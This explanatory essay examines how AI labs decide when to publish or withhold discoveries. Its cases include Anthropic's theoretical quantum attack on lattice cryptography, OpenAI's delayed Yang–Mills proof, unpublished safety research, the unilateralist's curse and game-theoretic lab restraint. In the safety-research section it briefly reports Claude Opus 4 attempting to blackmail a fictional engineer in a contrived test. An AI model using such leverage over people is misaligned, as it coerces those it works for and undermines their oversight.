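The November results concerned schemes that people do rely on. Anthropic showed its findings privately to several cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The company credited the discoveries to an unreleased Claude model.

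The main paper gives an algorithm for quantum computers that solves some of the structured-lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is faster than earlier methods once the problem is large enough. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the running time is quasi-polynomial if the problem grows in a particular way. Quasi-polynomial time grows much more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers expect an attacker to need.

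A method can be a mathematical breakthrough and still be useless to a thief. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/8) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Size of the problem (n) | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^2,197 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^8,192 steps | 2^4,096 steps |

If real keys correspond to the top row, the new attack is far slower than the old one against them. It is faster only in the bottom row, where neither attack could ever finish. It should still worry a designer, because making the problem eight times larger multiplies the old attack's exponent by eight but the new one's by only about two. Larger keys therefore add much less security than the designer had assumed.

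The real algorithm is at least as impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that month, judged that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That number has 302 digits. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would have about 116 digits. The best attacks already known need far less computation than 2^1,000 operations, and they are also impractical. Several news sites misprinted the figure as "21000". NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) made the same mistake and described the figure as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

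Anthropic also tried to extend the algorithm into a practical threat to widely used schemes and reported that it could not, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). It found no better attack for ordinary computers either. Its failure is evidence, but not proof, that no such extension exists. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it is unknown whether they could ever improve it enough to make it practical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, told Fortune that the gap between the theoretical result and a practical one remains very large, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

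The papers were useful mainly to people who choose encryption for the long term. Anthropic still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest schemes available, but said it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. The review group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because breaking the RSA systems they would otherwise keep using takes far fewer quantum resources. It also recommended hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group also asked NIST to standardise a wider range of schemes, even if that meant some loss of efficiency.

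Engineers need this kind of advice years in advance, and attackers couldn't use the algorithm in the meantime. A machine able to run it could also easily break RSA. Under the concrete-harm position, Anthropic was right to publish, and the dispute is about the two weeks before it did.

### How a theoretical result became a rumour about RSA

The scare grew in late November. On Friday the 27th, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the review group's website. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the link prompted speculation about a breakthrough, and that Weis then said the group was independent and his post was not an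 announcement.

By then a rumour was spreading that an AI lab had broken RSA. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* reports that Elon Musk amplified the claims and that the journal Nature asked whether AI had just broken internet encryption. Hours before the release, two Democratic members of Congress requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

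None of the four papers concerned RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had obtained a draft, said on Monday that he did not believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. He spoke up because he thought it responsible to calm the markets. On Tuesday he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason for the secrecy.

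Murray is right if the purpose of secrecy is to keep a weapon from attackers. Publishing on 16 November would not have helped attackers, and waiting until the 30th gave no one time to install a repair, because there was nothing to repair. The harm from the two-week delay is harder to judge. Officials, executives and engineers spent time on a danger that these papers did not pose, but nobody has shown a lasting loss.

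Much of the trouble in November came from hints, as some of the people who knew something said just enough to start others guessing. Anthropic had told the HAWK team about its attack weeks before publishing it, but fewer people knew then, and that longer silence seems to have caused no comparable trouble.

Anthropic could also have kept the papers private while speaking publicly about them. When the rumours began, it could have announced that outside experts were reviewing a theoretical result on lattices, that the result had nothing to do with RSA and that nobody needed to change anything. This might not have stopped the speculation, since Aaronson's assurance about deployed systems had not, but Aaronson could not speak for the company. Rival researchers would have learned from an announcement where to look, an effect Tao had noticed in mathematics. Because nobody could run the attack, this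 would have threatened Anthropic's claim to be first more than it threatened the public.

### The case for outside checking

Anthropic's best reason for waiting was that the result might have been wrong. In April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Eight days later, he acknowledged an error he did not know how to fix. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) praised the reviewers for finding the error so quickly and asked readers to imagine how different his essay would be if they had not.

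Chen's case can support either side. Open review found the error in less time than Anthropic spent on private review, and any expert could take part. But for eight days anyone relying on lattice-based encryption had to wonder whether it was safe, and resolving such a claim can take much longer. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. Two months later he was still revising it in response to critics who had published a theorem against his approach.

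The November result was also harder to check than the attack on HAWK. You can test a program that claims to break HAWK-256 by seeing whether it produces a key, but nobody has a machine that could run the new algorithm. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits made this point to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic published a version of its main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, which gives good reason to believe the theorems. But the company still needed cryptographers who had spent years on lattices to judge what the theorems mean for ML-KEM at the key sizes people use.

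The delay let the review group publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. Without the delay, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that nothing in use was broken, when many of them suspected the opposite. Since waiting left nobody exposed to attack, two weeks was a reasonable time to wait for an independent assessment. A short public notice during those weeks would probably have reduced the drawbacks of waiting.

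### What a practical break would have required

If the November paper had instead described a way to break ML-KEM on existing computers, Anthropic would have had to warn NIST, governments, browser makers and the large cloud companies before anyone else. Those companies could protect much of the web fairly quickly. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, says 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already uses post-quantum encryption. Many of these connections are hybrids that also use an elliptic-curve key, which an attacker without a quantum computer would still have to break.

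Other systems would take years. Many devices check their own software with signature schemes built into the hardware, so owners may have to replace the equipment to change them. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. The usual deadline for software bugs would pass long before they finished.

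Intelligence services and criminals can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have a method, a difficulty that most software bugs don't pose. A repair protects future messages but not those already recorded. For medical records or diplomatic cables, publishing the method would therefore do harm even after every live system had changed. This is a reason to keep a practical attack secret for longer than the repair takes, and perhaps to publish only a warning and the name of the broken scheme. Even the warning would start a race, since Luo's paper suggests that other people with capable models could soon find a weakness once they knew where to look.

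There is no agreed procedure for responding if an AI model finds an attack with immediate real-world effects. In July Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider how to respond in that case, and that the answer would need input from universities, governments and industry.

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption schemes in current use, but it did not describe the discoveries or name the schemes. In a separate statement with two other federal bodies, it said recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Google, Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that backed the faster move.

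Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important but could not yet give all the details. IBTimes UK's *Yes, It's a Big Deal* reports that he called it completely separate from Anthropic's papers and advised people to treat anything using RSA or elliptic curves as affected. He did not say that anyone had broken either.

Outsiders have had to infer the NSA's reasons from its wording. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the wording may point to a problem with some widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. Kobeissi called claims that such curves are broken a hypothesis. A flaw in the lattice standards is unlikely to have caused the alarm, because the NSA still requires the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as iTnews' *NSA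 says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* points out. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks thought the rumour that RSA had been broken prompted the warning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Vague warnings may also cost investors money. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell by almost 12% on 3 December, and Cloudflare's shares rose by 15% the next day, according to *Глава Cloudflare намекнул на угрозу страшнее взлома шифрования* (2026), a report from the Russian regional news site 72news.ru. The timing alone doesn't show how much of either movement the warnings caused.

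If the undisclosed discoveries are practical, supporters of the concrete-harm position should want the companies to withhold the method. Identifiable people would be at risk, and defenders can follow the NSA's advice, which is to list the encryption in use and replace the vulnerable parts, without knowing how the attack works. But nobody outside the briefings can tell whether the evidence is a working attack or another result like the lattice algorithm. Anyone can download Anthropic's four papers and look for mistakes, but the best public evidence for the December discoveries is indirect. Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, which suggests that its managers take the briefing seriously, though the company also gains customers when others take it seriously.

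## What does secrecy cost, and who should decide?

Officials would not describe the danger behind the December warnings about encryption. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had withheld a proof in mathematical physics without claiming that it was dangerous. The downsides of secrecy are easier to see in the OpenAI case, because there was no attack to prevent.

### Three discoveries, released in three ways

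On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three results from an unreleased model. It said it had proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn in every direction. The proof covers any number of dimensions, whereas mathematicians had previously proved the conjecture only up to three. OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption from 1999 that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically sound. Such a proof is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the best-known problems in mathematics.

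OpenAI published the Kakeya material for anyone to interpret, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It also published the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but asked an outside group to explain it. It withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof and let a committee of five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, decide when to release it. OpenAI called these outside experts "shepherds". It described the arrangement as an experiment in turning "raw research data into scientific understanding", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*.

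Danger doesn't explain which results were published and which were withheld. The Exponential Time Hypothesis bears on how fast computers can solve practical problems, and OpenAI published a disproof of it immediately. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called the withheld Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

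OpenAI said it waited because the proof was long and complex. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The model had written the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September, and a version in Lean that a computer could check was ready on 16 October. OpenAI's reason therefore no longer applied during the last ten days before the announcement.

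The committee then gave its own reason for holding back the proof. Its members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the Lean version, about a million lines of code. They still withheld the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", and Mint found that nobody had explained the decision.

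The committee made the written proof public about a month after the announcement and acknowledged "a good deal of controversy", as Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). It defended the delay by saying that OpenAI had brought its members an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and that they thought it responsible to check the claim before distributing it.

### The mathematicians' objections

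Some of the strongest criticism came from a group whose formation OpenAI had helped prompt. On 21 September OpenAI announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with Witten among its members. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. AGMAI can advise any AI company but has no power over the company's decisions.

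After more than 600 people answered AGMAI's request for views on how labs should release mathematics, its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommended publishing significant results as soon as possible, in repositories that no AI lab controls. It also recommended that labs disclose the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve. Without that last number, a list of successes could make a model look far more reliable than it is. If a machine-checked version would take too long, the lab should state how much has been checked. Under these recommendations, OpenAI could have published the Yang–Mills proof in September with a note that the checking was unfinished.

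On 25 October, the day before OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI advised companies not to choose in advance who sees a result first, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. It warned that doing so makes access unequal and lets a company benefit from the reputation of the experts it picks. After the announcement, AGMAI urged OpenAI to publish both versions of the Yang–Mills proof immediately, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Verge article. The group saw no scientific reason to wait, because OpenAI had said the Lean version was finished.

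The committee's concern about checking was reasonable, because a false proof of a famous problem can waste months of other people's time and few people could judge 1,147 pages quickly. But OpenAI had already announced the result, so the committee could not stop a mistaken claim from spreading, only keep people from examining it. Anthropic handled its lattice papers more sensibly, publishing them on the same day as the cryptographers' assessment.

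### What outside readers catch

An earlier OpenAI proof shows what those readers might have found. On 8 September the company published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI claimed that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where its motion stops being smooth, within a finite time. Alongside the written proof, OpenAI published a Lean version, which gave mathematicians confidence that the paper was worth the effort of reading.

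On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two separate proofs, Hindustan Times reported. If so, the theorem still holds, but the computer checked a different proof from the one mathematicians had spent four weeks trying to follow.

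Lean checks that each formal step follows from earlier ones, but not that the English paper describes the same steps or that the formal theorem is the one people wanted proved. Someone has to read both versions to find this kind of mistake, and Hansen's team could do so because both were public. Outsiders had neither version of the Yang–Mills proof until 10 November, and only the code for some time after that. The committee compared both versions, but it had only five members.

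An error is more likely to be found when more experts read the proof. Suppose each expert has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular error. A committee of five would find it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, while fifty readers would find it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Committee members may look harder than the average reader, which would narrow the gap, but each would need about a 65% chance of finding the error for the committee to do as well as the fifty readers.

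Secrecy also gave misleading descriptions time to gain acceptance. OpenAI had announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the established theory of elementary particles. When the manuscripts came out, Woit objected that the theory in them has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. He judged the material worthless after only a quick look, so that verdict deserves some caution. But other physicists can easily check whether the Higgs field is missing, and they had to wait a month for the manuscripts before they could do so.

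There is also a dispute over whether the Yang–Mills proof solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit notes that the problem's official statement excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the result. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations must contain some that settle towards a limit, but it may establish very little about that limit. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only that such a limit exists. The committee disagrees, and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official statement with Witten. Publication lets people other than Jaffe and his colleagues join the argument, even if it doesn't settle it.

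### Unequal access and doubtful motives

Early access gave the physicists on the committee weeks to work on material that their rivals could not see. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the experts would receive credit for the explanations they wrote. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Verge that large labs already have enough power without deciding who may take part. He asked why OpenAI could not release the proof and appoint an expert group at the same time.

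OpenAI had done that with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The group explaining the result included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis. SMARTmania reports that the group said its involvement did not certify the result, and that another member, Ryan Williams, said they had signed no secrecy agreement and would not be paid. Readers could get expert help without waiting.

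The Yang–Mills committee withheld its original text, but this soon stopped protecting much of its advantage. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive written explanations from it, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge motives. A company might announce an important result but withhold the proof because it wants experts to check it first, or because it plans to sell shares and wants headlines before scrutiny. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the proof. They can, however, check whether the secrecy ends when the stated reason for it does. OpenAI's proof stayed secret after the Lean version was finished and after the committee was satisfied. That is evidence that caution wasn't the only reason, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to mislead anyone, since the committee controlled the release by then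 and reportedly wanted to write its own account first.

Publishing everything at once has drawn complaints too. In early October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and mathematicians struggled to cope. Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study preferred the slower pace of releasing three results, but not the restricted access. AGMAI wants labs to help pay for the work of understanding what they release, and it wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money.

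### Safety research that stays inside the labs

When a lab delays publishing safety research, a rival may keep making a mistake the lab has learned to avoid, and that can hurt anyone who uses the rival's model, whereas a delay in publishing a mathematical proof mostly hurts scholars.

Nobody outside the labs knows how much safety research goes unpublished. The best evidence is about approval rules, and includes reports of an embargo at DeepMind and Carlini's first-hand complaints. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work had not been published, but he gave no count and did not say that anyone had blocked the work.

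The remaining evidence is anecdotes from people who did not give their names, and their accounts differ. One former OpenAI policy researcher described a growing number of hurdles to publishing, and said it was particularly hard to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of the technical staff recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, was mostly free to publish. Researchers at Anthropic described considerable freedom, limited by the time it takes to write a paper.

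Much unpublished work may be unfinished or too minor to write up. To show that a lab suppresses safety research, someone would need a record of its completed papers, the decision on whether to publish each one, and the reasons, and no such record is public.

There is reason to suspect that labs suppress some findings. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a contrived test. Many news stories treated this as a defect of Claude, although Anthropic later got similar behaviour from other companies' models. A lab that runs such a test and doesn't publish the result can look safer than one that does. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus et al., 2025) found a related incentive among self-driving car companies, which hold back crash data partly because they regard what they learn about safety as a competitive advantage.

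Some safety research also makes models more capable, as training on people's ratings did. Another example is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. For instance, a second model can point out errors in the first one's answer. That helps people catch dangerous mistakes, but it also gives a developer a more accurate signal for rewarding good answers during training, so the next model gets better at the task. A lab may therefore withhold such research for the same reasons it would withhold any other training method.

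Labs can share this work with one another without publishing it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the members exchange. University researchers don't get the work, though they might find mistakes in it or need it for their own research.

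### When any one lab can publish

So far, secrecy has done more harm than it has prevented. But suppose five labs have each made the same dangerous finding, and it ought to stay private. Any one of them can publish it, even if the other four object.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even if no lab is reckless or selfish. Each lab estimates the harm honestly, but some estimates are too low, and any lab whose estimate is low enough publishes. The most optimistic lab therefore decides for all five. If each has an independent 10% chance of underestimating the harm enough to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 labs, it is about 88%.

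This is the same calculation we used to show the value of having many readers, because one bad decision is enough to release a dangerous finding, just as one good reader is enough to expose an error.

The result depends on the decision rule. The table covers five hypothetical labs, each with a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful finding and the same chance of misjudging a useful one.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a useful finding stays hidden |
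|---|---|---|
| Any lab may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any lab may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and his colleagues proposed that people in this position should defer to the group. They can start by comparing their evidence. If that is impossible, a lab can suppose that it is the only one willing to publish. Four others with similar knowledge would then have decided against it, which is a reason to think its own estimate of the harm is too low. Under the stricter principle of conformity, a lab should hold back even if it still disagrees.

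Two students released their copy of GPT-2 while other groups kept theirs private. No widespread abuse is known to have followed, so the students may have been right to release it.

Deferring to a majority of labs is risky because they may make the same mistakes. Majority voting has low error rates only if the labs' mistakes are independent, but the labs hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and share some commercial interests. If all five shared the same misjudgement, a vote would be no better than one lab's opinion. If the finding were that a safeguard they all use doesn't work, publication would embarrass every lab. Most might vote to withhold it, and a lab that published anyway would be doing the public a favour. A lab should therefore give more weight to the others' restraint when they can point to a danger than when they all have something to lose from publication.

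To defer to others, a lab also has to know who else has the finding, and it may be unable to ask without revealing what it found. An outside body that receives reports in confidence could solve this problem, if the labs trusted it.

### The bird-flu papers

Biologists tried outside review in 2011, when two teams produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the way people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

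The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government planned to combine this redaction with managed access, giving the details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations. But nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified or for sending the material across borders.

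The board changed its mind at the end of March 2012, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. The researchers had clarified their results, including that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. The majority concluded that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The government had also just adopted a new policy for overseeing such research. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

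The review can be read as a success, because outside questions made the authors explain their findings better and the board revised its advice when the evidence changed. But Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the March meeting had been set up more to find a way out of a difficult situation than to weigh the risks. Full publication had also become more attractive because the details were hard to share privately, a reason unrelated to how dangerous the details were.

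No known attack has used either paper, but that doesn't establish who was right about a small chance of a catastrophe. The eighteen experts split 12 to 6 even though they had the same papers and briefings, so a lab that consults only one or two outsiders could easily get either answer.

The review also started late, after the teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his at a conference in September 2011. Reviewers who see a project before it begins can suggest a safer experiment, but this board saw the papers when it could only recommend what to publish.

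### Lab, panel, journal or government?

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They found that 59% agreed that research institutions should review work before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly. About 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The results are dated, since the survey took place while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Only 17% of those invited took part, and the question about review described a serious discussion of ethics without saying who could forbid publication.

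It makes sense for the lab to judge first. Its staff know the work best, can assess it within days and can keep a dangerous detail secret while they do. But the lab gains or loses money from the decision, and it doesn't know what its competitors are holding back. It is most trustworthy when it decides against its own interests, such as by publishing an embarrassing weakness.

An expert panel can correct for the lab's interests only if the lab doesn't control it. AGMAI is independent but can't make OpenAI publish anything. The Yang–Mills committee could decide when to publish, but OpenAI had chosen its members. A better panel would combine AGMAI's independence with the committee's access to the documents. It would also need members from more than one speciality. Woit complained that Jaffe was the only one of the five physicists who was an expert in constructing such theories rigorously. A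 panel judging an attack on software would similarly need people who repair software as well as people who break it.

Journals and conferences have some power over academics. The NeurIPS conference, for example, rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after consulting ethics advisers. Journals and conferences have much less power over a company that can publish its findings on its own website. Their editors and reviewers also see only the papers that authors submit, so they can reject a dangerous paper but won't learn that a lab has withheld a useful one.

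Unlike the others, a government may have secret information about attackers, can warn the operators of vital systems, and can order a lab to stay silent or to disclose. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. Such powers are useful if a finding could kill large numbers of people, but officials can abuse them or use them too readily, and outsiders may be unable to see why officials used them. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average trust score of only 0.73 out of 3 for shaping AI in the public interest, while international and non-governmental scientific bodies scored above 2.

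Who should decide depends on how long a finding would be withheld and how much harm it could do. A lab can reasonably decide by itself to delay a paper for a few weeks while someone fixes a flaw. It has a much weaker claim to decide alone to withhold a finding permanently, because nobody else could then notice a mistake. An independent panel could review those decisions, and a government could step in where the possible harm is extreme. But a panel can review only the labs that agree to give it access, and a government's orders apply only within its borders.

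## Can one lab's restraint last while its competitors carry on?

Competitors beyond the reach of any panel or government can continue whatever work a careful lab gives up. Many people conclude that restraint is pointless, because a lab that holds back falls behind, its rivals do the work anyway, and the public is no safer. In game theory terms, holding back is not an equilibrium, because any one lab gains by going ahead while the others wait.

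People inside the labs reason this way too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employees wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to help develop ways to slow down together (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

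The argument conflates three kinds of restraint: withholding a method, withholding a result, and not doing the work at all. They differ in how much a lab gains by abandoning them and in how likely its rivals are to notice.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to hold back or go ahead with a risky piece of work. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

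| | Lab B holds back | Lab B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Lab A goes ahead** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets a payoff of 5 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go ahead and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

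Restraint can last if the labs face the same choice again and again. Suppose each holds back until the other goes ahead, and from then on always goes ahead itself. A lab that breaks ranks gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Let w be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. Holding back is at least as good as breaking ranks if

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, permanent restraint is worth 15 and breaking ranks is worth 9. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and breaking ranks about 5.4.

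The weight a lab gives the future depends on its patience and on whether it expects a next round. A company about to run out of money gives the future little weight. So does one that believes the first lab to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently, because it sees the present round as the last that matters.

This calculation assumes that each lab sees immediately what the other has done. If B can go ahead secretly for two rounds before A notices, the necessary weight rises from 0.5 to 0.71. With four secret rounds it is 0.84, and if A never notices, no weight below 1 is enough. Permanent retaliation also means that one false accusation would end restraint forever. The labs could agree to resume restraint after two rounds of punishment, but this weaker threat would raise the necessary weight from 0.5 to about 0.62.

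The payoffs are open to dispute. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Someone who fears a disaster no matter which lab does the work might value going ahead alone at 2 instead of 5. Neither lab would then gain by abandoning mutual restraint, even in a single round. Each would still go ahead if it expected the other to, so the labs would need assurance of each other's restraint more than a threat of punishment.

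### Why the three kinds of restraint differ

One lab's restraint can last when it is withholding a valuable training method. Secrecy protects the lab's advantage whether or not its rivals publish their methods, so each lab has reason to keep such methods secret without any agreement. OpenAI hid how it trained o1 partly for this reason, and DeepMind reportedly delayed its most commercially sensitive papers.

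Labs may need a pact to get safety methods published. Every lab gains if all share what they know about preventing accidents, but each may prefer to read the others' work and keep its own secret. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes an advantage in recruiting that works against this preference. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

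Headline results differ again, because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. A lab that withholds a proof of a famous conjecture may find it worth little once a rival publishes one. Rivals notice a publication immediately, so no lab can abandon restraint in secret. But retaliation can't restore the loser's priority, and the labs can't compete for the same result again.

Forgoing research is the hardest kind of restraint to sustain, because it can require a lab to give up the most and because a competitor can train a model for months without outsiders knowing. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A promise to withhold a model from the public is easier to check, but it does little to limit acceleration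 because the lab can still use that model to build the next one.

### The race for the Millennium Prize Problems

On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They had begun training a new model four days earlier, and its early test results were unusually good. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the rumour and the results together inspired it to try the model on every Millennium problem still open.

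OpenAI also gave the model some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents, copies of the model that could exchange messages, took about 50 hours to settle a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had roughly 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

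The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later realised that it was about Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, which is not a Millennium problem. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI started only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of the problems, but OpenAI says it realised Anthropic was involved only after it had started.

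OpenAI therefore raced to match a result that nobody had achieved. It would probably have tested its new model on hard mathematics anyway, since it had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year. The rumour more plausibly affected how soon it did so and how much it spent. After checking its proof, OpenAI offered Alpöge and Buckmaster a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It learned what they had solved only after making the offer. The pair released their Euler work in a form that Buckmaster regretted, instead of spending more weeks making it readable.

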